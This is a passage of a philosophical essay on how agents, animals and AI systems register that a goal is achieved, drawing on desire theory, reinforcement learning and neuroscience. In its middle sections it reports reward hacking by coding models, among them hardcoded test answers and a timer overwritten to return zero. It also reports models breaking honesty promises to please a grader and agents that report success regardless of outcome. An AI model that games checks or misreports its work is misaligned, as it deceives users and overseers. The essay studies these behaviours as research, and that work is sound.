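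If I want chocolate and find some in the fridge, my desire ends, and I am more likely to go to the fridge next time. A punch ends my desire for an apple, but it doesn't teach me to seek a punch the next time I want an apple. Chandler gives the example of a glass of sour milk, which can end hunger without making anyone more likely to drink sour milk again.

Whyte's account suits learned agents rather well, because training by reward has the same structure. A flat battery earns no reward, so training does not strengthen whatever led to it, and Whyte's account therefore does not count a flat battery as the robot's goal.

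Whyte himself saw that the two conditions were not enough. Suppose a woman wants cherries, and someone slips some into her handbag while she isn't looking. She now has what she wanted, but her desire doesn't go away and nothing reinforces what she did. Or suppose she wants to eat genuine cherries but can't tell them from good imitations. The imitations end her desire and reinforce what she did to get them, although they are not what she wanted.

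Whyte therefore added that the conditions must hold in "normal" circumstances. He proposed that an outcome is what the agent wants if it would still end and reinforce the desire however much the agent's senses improved. With better senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations. Defining "normal" circumstances as those in which the desire ends exactly when it is fulfilled would be circular, and defining them as the usual ones would fail because people might usually be mistaken.

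Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we must know what an agent wants before we can say what would improve its senses. It does not help much to reply that better senses simply tell more things apart, whatever the agent wants. Suppose that bright shades ended the lamp robot's search during training and earned it reward. A sharper camera could distinguish lamplight from sunlight, but also a new bulb from an old one and a clean shade from a dusty one. The designer knows that only the first distinction matters because she knows that the goal is a lit lamp. But if all the bright shades earned the same reward, nothing in the robot's own history singles out that distinction. Sharper senses might also change what an agent wants, as when someone who develops a finer palate comes to like only cherries of a certain acidity.

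So the appeal to "normal" conditions does not make the account work for a goal like a lit lamp, though goals inside the agent don't need that appeal. Some philosophers have restricted the account to urges like thirst and itching, and take the object of the urge to be an experience, such as the feeling of drinking. That feeling satisfies the urge without any belief about it. A signal is enough here because the goal is itself an internal state. But a robot with a goal of this kind would want a bright reading, and the delusion box could supply that.

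Some desires cannot be ended by their own fulfilment. Whyte's examples include the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants should prosper. He hoped to derive the content of such desires indirectly, by using basic desires to work out what beliefs mean and then using those beliefs to work out the content of the other desires. Chandler objects that this method cannot get started, because Whyte defines what makes a belief true by its contribution to fulfilling any desire it might combine with. One would first need to know the content of all those desires, including the ones still to be explained. An agent asked to schedule a message for next week has a goal like these desires. The message will arrive after the agent has stopped, so something other than its arrival has to end the agent's work.

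### Feedback loops

An engineer can leave aside the question of what a desire is and build something that stops at the right time. A feedback controller measures a quantity, subtracts the measurement from a target and acts to reduce the difference:

e = target − measurement

If the target is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error e is 3 and the heating runs. When e reaches 0, the heating stops. If someone then opens a window and the room cools, e rises and the heating comes on again. The controller therefore responds both when the room reaches the target and when it drops below it again, without any memory of having heated the room.

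In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made a loop of this kind, which they called test-operate-test-exit, the basic unit of behaviour. Someone hammering in a nail tests whether the head sticks up, strikes it if it does, tests again, and moves on once it is flush. Loops can contain other loops. The "strike" step, for example, has its own tests for whether the hammer is up or down.

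The test gives a better answer to Wittgenstein than Russell had. If a punch stops me hammering, the nail still sticks up, and the loop has not reached its exit. A carpenter who always gives up halfway still has a flush nail as the condition for finishing. But this answer depends on a standard for success that exists before the behaviour ends, which Russell had tried to do without. Baumann also raises the opposite problem, that Russell's theory has trouble distinguishing a desire from the workings of a thermostat. Someone who thinks a signal is enough can accept this and say a thermostat has a very simple goal.

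The controller has no way to detect a wrong measurement, because it has nothing to compare the measurement with. A lamp placed under the thermostat will warm it and turn off the heating in a cold room. An engineer can add a second thermometer, a record of recent readings, and a rule for what to do when they disagree. With enough additions like these, the system will have something close to a belief state. For the purpose of stopping on time, then, the two views differ less than they seem to. How much of this machinery an agent should have depends on how often its sensors are wrong.

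### Reward as the measure of every goal

Reinforcement learning extends the idea from temperature to goals of any kind. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, formulated the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. On this hypothesis, lighting lamps, cooking dinner and winning at chess differ in where the number comes from, but each can be described as getting as much of it as possible.

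Silver, Singh and colleagues went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To get it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. Another is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. It needs to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and it may need to encourage young children to make less mess.

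The title sounds like support for the view that a signal is enough, but the proposal is about what has to be present in training. It does not say that the trained agent can do without representations. The kitchen robot gets its reward only if it can tell whether a plate is clean, so Silver and colleagues expect training to produce this ability. That is a large part of what the other side says the robot must have. Their proposal also leaves room for the gap between the signal and the goal condition. In a footnote, they suggest that occasional human inspection could supply the measure of cleanliness, and a robot could satisfy the inspector by hiding the dirty plates. (Alex Turner's argument that trained agents need not pursue reward at all is a separate challenge.)

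The main published reply, *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) by Vamplew and colleagues, argues that a single reward number can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and that relying on one carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They want agents to have separate rewards for separate objectives. Suppose an owner wants the lamp on and the house quiet, and the robot gets one point for each. The robot couldn't tell from a total of 1 which goal had been met, but it could from two separate numbers. Vamplew and colleagues therefore argue for more signals, but leave open whether the agent also needs a belief about the lamp.

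### What the prediction error marks

If an internal signal is enough, one should be able to say which signal it is. The prediction error may look like the obvious choice, since it often jumps when something goes well. For one step of behaviour, it is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on that step, V(now) is the value of the state the agent was in, and V(next) is the value of the state it has reached. Suppose the robot is about to press a switch and its value estimate, V(now), is 0.6. The lamp comes on, the robot receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends, so V(next) is 0. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

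The algorithm uses this error to correct the estimate. If it moves the estimate halfway towards the outcome after each success, V goes from 0.6 to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.95, and the error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1. Once the robot fully expects to succeed, V is 1 and δ is 0. A robot that stopped only when the error was positive would therefore work while it was learning but fail to stop once it had become reliable.

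Other moments in the robot's day make the problem clearer. The numbers are invented, with γ = 0.9.

| What happens | V(now) | r | V(next) | δ | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot opens a door and unexpectedly finds a switch within reach | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | off |
| The robot lights the lamp, having been unsure that it would | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | on |
| The robot lights the lamp, as it fully expected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on |
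| The robot presses a switch it knows to be dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| The robot fully expects success and the bulb blows | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | off |

The largest positive prediction error comes while the lamp is still off, and an error of zero can occur with either complete success or complete failure. The prediction error marks surprise, which a learning rule needs, not completion. By contrast, the error in a feedback controller measures the distance to the target and is zero only when the reading has reached it.

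A defender of the signal view therefore has to name another quantity, and the best candidate is probably the value of stopping. The signal can't be the reward itself for most deployed agents, because they no longer receive it. It can't be the value of the current state either, because that is just as low after success as it is when success is impossible.

Suppose the robot gets 1 for stopping with the lamp on and 0 for stopping with it off. If it has learned its values accurately, then in any situation

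value of stopping = 1 × P(lamp on) + 0 × P(lamp off) = P(lamp on)

The robot can compare this with the value of doing something else. The camera from the earlier example reads "lit" 95% of the time if the lamp is on and 10% of the time if it is off. Before the robot looks, the chance that the lamp is on is 0.7, so stopping is worth 0.7. The robot could instead look once, stop if the reading is "lit", and otherwise press the toggle and then stop. With each extra step discounted by 0.9, this plan is worth 0.9 × 0.665 + 0.81 × 0.27 ≈ 0.82, so the robot looks first. After a "lit" reading, stopping is worth about 0.96 and any plan that takes another step is worth at most 0.9, so the robot stops without having been given a threshold.

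This is a strong result for the signal view, since a learned value can make the robot look and stop when it should. It is also slightly awkward for that view, because the value equals the probability that the lamp is on, which the other side calls the robot's belief. The value and the probability differ when the rewards change. If the owner starts giving 2 points for a lit lamp, an accurately learned value of stopping doubles, although the evidence about the lamp is the same. A value of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance of one point or a 35% chance of two, so the owner would have to know how the robot's rewards were set to learn from it whether her lamp is on. The value and the probability can also differ in a new house. A network that learned its values in shaded rooms may give a bright lampshade the same high value in a sunny room, unless it has learned to account for the sun.

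### Hunger neurons that respond before the meal

Animals offer some evidence about how a real completion signal might work. AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus, become active when the body is short of energy. Earlier experiments had shown that stimulating them makes well-fed mice eat voraciously, and that silencing or destroying them stops mice from eating. This looks much like Russell's push. The standard account was that the neurons monitor hormones and nutrients in the blood, so their activity would fall gradually as the animal ate.

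Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by recording from the neurons in awake mice. They used a virus to make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in the brain. They fasted ten mice overnight, then gave each a pellet of chow. Within five minutes the glow had fallen by 37%, and on average 96% of the change had happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. The response appeared on the first trial, so the mice did not have to learn it during the experiment.

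The signal is an average over many cells, so a 37% fall does not mean that the neurons went silent. However, recordings from individual neurons gave a similar result. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports that their firing changed within minutes or even seconds in response to food and food-related cues.

A mouse that has just seen a pellet is still short of energy, but activity in the neurons that drive it to look for food has already dropped, which supports the signal view in one respect. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that the drop stops the mouse from foraging once it has found something to eat. Zachary Knight, who led the work, told UCSF (2015) that drugs aimed at these neurons might affect the decision to go to the grocery store but not necessarily the decision to take another bite. The team's recordings show that the drop comes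 at the right moment to end the search, but not that it causes the search to end.

Other results from the same experiments are harder to fit to a simple trigger:

| What the mice encountered | Change in the AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| Chow, after a night without food | −37% at 5 minutes |
| Chow, when already well fed | −5%, no different from an inedible object |
| Peanut butter, after a night without food | −54% at 5 minutes |
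| Peanut butter, when already well fed | −24% at 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter in a container they could see and smell but not open | −39% at 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter they could only smell | −12% at 1 minute, gone within 8 minutes |

When the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, the signal rose again, but much more slowly than it had fallen. It therefore responds to how good the food is, whether the mouse can reach it, and later evidence that the food is gone. Chen, Lin and colleagues interpret the signal as a forecast of how eating will change the neurons' own activity. That would fit the wider pattern described in *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, whose introduction cites Pavlov's finding that food cues start saliva and stomach secretions before a meal.

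The signal responds to evidence about food and probably guides the search for it, so it has much of what a belief-like confirmation requires. It is unclear from the recordings whether the signal represents food or only changes with the things that usually accompany food. Either way, it tracks the availability of food, which is the goal of foraging. The goal of feeding is to restore the body's energy, and the drop in the signal does not end the pursuit of that goal, because the mice went on to eat afterward.

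If the AgRP neurons that make mice eat have already quietened before the mice start eating, it is not clear why they eat at all. Chen, Lin and colleagues consider the possibility that a small group of these neurons behaves differently from the rest, but think it unlikely to be the main explanation. They suggest instead that AgRP neuron activity is unpleasant, as hunger is. Finding food relieves the feeling for a while, and the mouse learns from experience that it comes back if it doesn't eat. This is close to Russell's theory with Whyte's addition. It also explains how the sight of food can bring a mouse relief without being what the mouse wants.

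### Rats that stimulate their own brains

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiment behind the word "wireheading". The experiment is also the classic demonstration that a signal can replace any outside goal. Rats in a small box sometimes step on a pedal by accident, so the comparison with unrewarded pressing is important. In one version of the apparatus, rats with no current pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because they stood on the pedal to look out, and five times an hour or less after that. When pressing delivered current, they pressed 200 or more times an hour from the start. According to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's later rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour, and some kept going for 24 hours without rest.

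The rats received no food, water or other reward for pressing, so an internal event can be enough to teach an animal a behaviour and keep it going. This is good evidence that learning does not require the animal to represent some outside goal as achieved. It is weaker evidence about whether normal goals work this way, since an electrode bypasses whatever the brain usually does to determine that something good has happened.

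The rats' pressing is poor evidence that an animal can tell from this kind of signal when to stop. Russell expected a cycle to end in rest or in action that only keeps things as they are, and the pressing might just count as such action. But a rat that presses for 24 hours has not registered that anything is finished. Whyte's account requires one event both to end the desire and to reinforce what led to it. In these rats, the current reinforced the pressing but did not bring it to an end. A lamp robot with only this kind of signal could learn to light lamps, but its designer would still have to add something to make it stop.

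## The view that reward shapes an agent without being its goal

In Olds and Milner's experiment, the electric current reinforced the rats' pedal pressing and was also its goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to assume that reward plays both roles in artificial agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward changes an agent during training, but that the trained agent need not value reward or even represent it. If he is right, we should not look to the reward signal to explain how an agent registers that it has finished.

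Turner's argument starts from how the training algorithm uses a reward. Suppose part of the lamp robot's network responds to seeing a switch by making the arm reach for it. The lamp comes on, the reward arrives, and the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the reach. Those computations deal with switches and arms, so the robot gets better at finding and pressing switches. If the robot had reached for the switch because it expected a reward, the algorithm would have strengthened that motive instead, and Turner accepted that this could lead to wireheading. But he saw no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward early in training than to think about the colour of the walls.

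Turner also imagines a person who trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out that it could press the button itself, and that this would make it more likely to press it again. If training has shaped the robot to deal with rubbish, this discovery gives it no reason to press the button. It may even give it a reason not to, because a robot that keeps pressing the button leaves rubbish on the floor. Everitt and colleagues designed agents that reason similarly, judging any change to their reward function by their current one. Turner expects ordinary training to have a similar result.

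Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward, as training does, need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and it did not produce people who single-mindedly pursue that. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If the lamp is the only yellow object in every training room, a robot that seeks yellow things gets as much reward as one that seeks lit lamps or one that seeks reward. This works as a rebuttal, but if all these robots get the same reward, the amount they get is no reason to expect the lamp-seeker either. Turner therefore has to rely on his claim about which computations are there to strengthen.

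Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could manage. Turner points out that a person who explored that much would eventually cross the world to take cocaine.

### Two levers

A network small enough to write out shows how reward can shape behaviour and then drop out. The network chooses between two levers and has no inputs. Its one adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p that it pulls the left lever:

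p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly to make rewarded actions more probable. With a learning rate of 1, it changes θ as follows:

- after a left pull, by reward × (1 − p);
- after a right pull, by −reward × p.

The network starts at θ = 0, so it pulls left half the time. Its first three rewarded pulls raise that to 62%, then 71%, then 76%, and eventually it almost always pulls left. The developer then freezes the network and swaps the payouts, so pulling left earns nothing. The network still almost always pulls left. Reward was only a multiplier in the rule that changed θ, and nothing in the network detects it.

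Even if training resumes, the network adapts slowly. Suppose p, the probability of pulling left, has reached 0.99. An unrewarded left pull changes nothing, because the rule multiplies the update by the reward, which is 0. The network has to pull right by chance, which happens about once in 100 pulls, and the first rewarded right pull lowers p only to 0.97.

Critics of Turner point to a network that has a memory and sees the payout of each pull. The same algorithm trains it over many games in which the payouts sometimes swap without warning, and then the developer freezes its weights. After a swap, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the other, because it has learned to treat payouts as evidence of which lever is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better lever pays 80% of the time, the worse one pays 20%, and the chance that they have swapped is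 1%. Each failure on the lever that used to be better is four times as likely if they have swapped. Four failures in a row therefore take the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 256:99, and the other lever becomes the better bet.

The critics conclude that this network optimises reward. It does use reward as an input, which the network without inputs could not do. But it could also be described as using payouts to find out which lever works. The two descriptions imply different behaviour only if someone shows the network false payouts, and it would probably follow those, since nothing in its training taught it to disregard them.

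### What Turner still claims

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free algorithm does not build an explicit model of the world and use it to look ahead. REINFORCE and PPO are examples. Developers have used PPO widely to train language models, so some critics' view that the remaining class is narrow and largely obsolete seems too strong. But the restriction does not rule out every counterexample. A model-free algorithm trained the network with a memory, and what the network learned still responds to reward.

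Many people later saw the behaviour of language models as a different reason to think Turner was wrong. By 2025, models trained on coding tasks often cheated, for example by writing a test's expected answers directly into a program instead of making the program work. People call this reward hacking, and it looks like the behaviour of something that wants reward. In a follow-up, Turner replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. An agent might try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. Or it might find an unintended way to produce work that scores well, which he calls specification gaming. He thinks almost all the observed cheating is specification gaming, whereas his essay was about the first kind. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward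 function, which the model hardly ever did.

The distinction is sound but less clear in some cases. One model that was supposed to make a program run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or an input to it. The distinction also matters little to the user of an agent that fakes its test results, because the program is broken regardless of the agent's goal.

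Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would learn about reward too late for training to build its motives around it. Language models read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He now thinks that agents which pursue reward are more likely than he did then, but still predicts that standard training will not produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system that could either get more reward or finish the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to act on the reward signal itself, without having been instructed or specially trained to maximise reward.

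### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its work) behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit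 promise to be honest.

The team did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep the promise. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They limit their claims to the tasks they tested, mostly coding, and acknowledge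 that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have biased the results.

These results do not meet Turner's criterion, because the model never had the choice of getting a reward without finishing the task. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. But the late version seems to represent its grader and to act on what it believes the grader rewards, which fits Turner's revised account better than his original one. An agent like this might stop when it judges that a grader would accept its work. A belief would then govern when it stops, but that belief would be about the grader, so the agent could stop while the lamp was still off.

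### Planning with a learned value

Agents that plan raise a further problem for Turner, because they choose actions by comparing imagined futures and need some way to score them. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead through many possible continuations. It can use the actual result only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, it rates the position with a value function learned in training. Its search therefore maximises mostly the learned value.

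Suppose the lamp robot plans in the same way and compares two futures. In one, the lamp is on behind a thick shade. In the other, the lamp is off and the robot has opened the curtains on a sunny day. The reward function would give these futures 1 and 0, but the robot learned its value function in rooms with thin shades, and that function gives them 0.4 and 0.8. The robot therefore opens the curtains. Further training would correct the error, but a robot that has stopped learning will repeat it the next day.

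The robot never consults the reward, which supports Turner in one respect, but it consults a learned value, which supports the signal view. The two sides disagree about how much this value can differ from the reward. In a small world that the agent can explore fully, training may bring the value close to the reward. In a large world with many irreversible actions, the agent cannot try enough actions to find all the errors in the value.

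### Target states and success metrics

*Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, proposes that the dispute arises partly because "goal" has two meanings. A target state is a state of the world that the agent's actions aim at, such as the lamp being on. A success metric is the quantity the agent uses to learn which states are worth aiming at. The essay accepts Turner's point that agents typically don't learn to aim at reward as such, but holds that reward is a success metric, which an agent optimises while it is still learning.

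The main argument for this concerns agents that have to divide their time between using what they know and learning more. Suppose the lamp robot gets one press each evening. A familiar switch works 60% of the time. A new switch either always works or never does, with equal probability. With one evening left, the robot should use the familiar switch, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. With two evenings left, using the familiar switch twice gives an expected 1.2 evenings of light. Trying the new switch first gives 0.5 on the first evening and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on the second, because the robot can keep using the new switch if it worked and go back to the familiar one if it didn't. The total is 1.3, so the robot should try the new switch first.

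To make this comparison, the robot must measure light tonight and information useful tomorrow in the same quantity. The essay adds that many neuroscientists think animals have such a quantity, a "common currency" of value, though the idea has critics. The argument persuasively shows that a continual learner needs some measure of success, but that measure need not be the reward signal, since the sum above counts evenings of light. The argument also does not apply to an agent whose weights no longer change, unless the agent learns from what it sees during a task, as the network with a memory does. An agent that learns in neither way acts on target states it acquired earlier.

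On this view, the reward signal helps to determine what the robot aims at during training. On a particular evening, the robot's representation of the room guides its arm to the switch. The reward hypothesis could therefore be a good account of how agents acquire goals without being an account of what they aim at.

### Reward as evidence

In a comment, paul_dfr, who posted the essay, distinguishes two readings of a reward signal. The signal may be what an agent optimises, or it may be evidence about what the agent optimises. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx defends the second reading at length in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), so paul_dfr is probably de Font-Reaulx.

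He starts with a puzzle about what serves as reward in people. It should be simple enough to come from innate signals, such as the taste of sugar, but it should also be what we ultimately try to achieve. If it is just the innate signal, then science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If it is achieving our considered goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain where those goals came from. If we learned them, something else must have guided the learning.

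De Font-Reaulx compares reward to vision. When the brain uses a signal from the eye to judge how far away an object is, it estimates the distance, not the signal. In the same way, he thinks, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to maximise. On this view, a reward produced by pressing a button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knows its source can discount it. Learning from the signal still works if the signal is correct on average. If it is systematically misleading, for example because basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the estimate never settles on the right answer.

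This is similar to Hibbard's proposal to score the world through a model, except that the agent is also uncertain about what is valuable. It explains why someone might refuse to press the button. But it requires the mind to represent basic value separately from the signals, and de Font-Reaulx proposes it mainly as an account of natural minds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm treats the number it receives as correct, so a designer who wanted such an agent would probably have to build in the uncertainty. On the evidential reading, a reward that arrives when the lamp comes on is evidence about how good a lit lamp is, but the robot would still need another way to tell whether the lamp is on.

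### A network that looks for cheese

An early attempt to find goals inside a trained network gave Turner's view some support. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023), to which Turner contributed, examined a network that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty top-right corner. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

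About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, or channels, laid out roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location and replaced their activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 activations at this stage was often enough to send the network towards a chosen spot, though this worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

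The network thus represented where the cheese was, and that representation helped steer it. The trips to the empty corner also show that a tendency shaped by reward can outlast the reward. But the network was small and had only one kind of task, and Mini and colleagues studied where it headed, not how it registered that it had arrived.

### Value-like features inside language models

Researchers have since looked for quantities like value and prediction error inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which it made two choices in a row and then received points. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it had to find the better choices from the text of the prompt, which included the points, and it often did. The team used sparse autoencoders, which break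 a network's activations into simpler features, and compared those features with the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm playing the same game. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. When the team switched off this one feature, the model played significantly worse.

This is good evidence that a language model can compute something like a prediction error and use it. But Llama, like the lever network with a memory, was playing a game with explicit rewards. Similar signals appeared when the model learned which items follow each other in a sequence, a task with no rewards, so they may be part of learning from a prompt in general.

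Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models solving problems without a score in the prompt. They trained a probe to estimate, from a model's activations, the chance that the model would answer correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the lowest-weighted, and found that it still worked with less than 1% of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons". They also trained a probe to detect paragraphs that sharply raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer, and call the neurons it relied on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells associated with prediction errors.

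To find out whether the value neurons mattered, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reinforcement learning had trained to reason. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also compared different kinds of task, zeroing neurons in a single layer:

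| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | recall of facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | recall of facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These effects are large, but they don't show that the model uses an estimate of its own success. The neurons might support reasoning in some other way and also happen to predict success. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that simply have large activations. The neurons also don't predict success very well before the model starts to answer. Their average AUROC was 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. At the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 0.8, which is closer to what registering success would require.

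Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine neurons to choose between possible next steps, which raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 66.1% with random choice to 72.3%. An outside program, not the model itself, read the signal and made the choice.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for representations of the grader in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of one in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader. When the researchers weakened a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is more direct evidence than a probe alone that a model can use a representation connected with reward. It is evidence against the strong reading of Turner's essay, that trained agents generally lack such representations,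 but not against the claim that an agent can do without them.

### Stopping from habit

If reward only shapes an agent, an agent whose weights are frozen could stop at the right time without receiving a reward or believing that it has succeeded. Training reinforces stopping in situations where stopping was rewarded. Whether the agent also learns to check its work depends on whether checking led to more reward.

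Suppose the lamp robot has just pressed a switch that works with probability q. As before, it gets a reward of 1 for stopping with the lamp on, and each extra step multiplies that reward by 0.9. If it stops at once, it can expect a reward of q. It could also look at the lamp with a perfect camera, stop if the lamp is on, and otherwise press once more and then stop. That plan is worth

0.9q + 0.81(1 − q)q

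which is more than q only if the switch fails more than about 12% of the time.

If the training switches fail one time in five, checking the lamp earns an average reward of 0.85 and stopping at once earns 0.80, so training favours a robot that checks. If they fail one time in twenty, checking earns 0.89 and stopping at once earns 0.95, so training favours a robot that presses the switch and stops. That robot's network does not need to represent the lamp after the press. Language-model agents that report success whatever has happened may have learned a similar habit. One theorem about world models suggests that an agent with this habit cannot perform very well across a wide range of goals, but a robot that only lights lamps may not need to.

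The robot that never looks at the lamp is right 95% of the time in the training house, so an observer could easily think it knows when the lamp is on. In a home where the switch fails half the time, it still presses the switch once and stops, leaving the room dark half the time.

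## What counts as a belief in an artificial agent

Suppose a robot presses a lamp's switch once, stops and reports "done". Whether it believes that the lamp is on depends on what a belief is, and so does the strength of the claim that an agent needs a belief to register success. If believing that the lamp is on just means behaving suitably, every competent lamp robot has the belief, and hardly anyone would dispute the claim. The claim is stronger if a belief has to be a stored representation of the lamp, because a competent robot might lack one.

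### Representation, disposition and prediction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism, on which a believer has an internal representation of what it believes. The representation must also play the right role. Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, often list four parts of that role. In the lamp robot's case:

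- looking at the lit lamp in good conditions puts the robot in the state;
- so does working out that the lamp is on from other things it believes;
- the state combines with what the robot wants to produce actions;
- if someone asks, and the robot is sincere, it says that the lamp is on.

A memory entry reading "lamp: on" could meet all four conditions. A timer has none of the causes and only some of the effects.

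In Fred Dretske's version of representationalism, what an internal state represents depends on its function. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water low in oxygen, which suits them. Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of this water because their function is to indicate it. He did not think that the bacteria have beliefs, since they lack an integrated set of such systems acquired partly by learning. He regarded how rich the set must be as largely a matter of terminology. Training could give a state in the lamp robot such a function. But, as with Whyte's account of desire, reward alone may not determine whether that function is to indicate a lit lamp or a bright shade.

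Dispositionalists define belief by what the believer would do, say or feel. An example in the encyclopedia is Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. Early dispositionalists failed to define each belief purely by outward behaviour, because behaviour also depends on desires and other beliefs. For example, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

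Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known recent defender of this approach, counts dispositions to have private responses, such as feeling surprise or drawing a conclusion, as part of belief. He also treats each belief as a stereotype that someone can match in some respects and not others, so a person can be in between believing and not believing. He sees this as an advantage over representationalism. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes do not rescue the account.

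A belief that a goal has been met is an awkward case for dispositionalists, because its main effect is that the agent stops doing something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. If a robot wants only a lit lamp and the lamp is lit, doing nothing satisfies its desires. But a robot with a jammed motor also does nothing. The dispositions that reveal whether a robot has the belief are what it would do if the lamp went out, if its owner asked about the lamp, or if its next job needed light.

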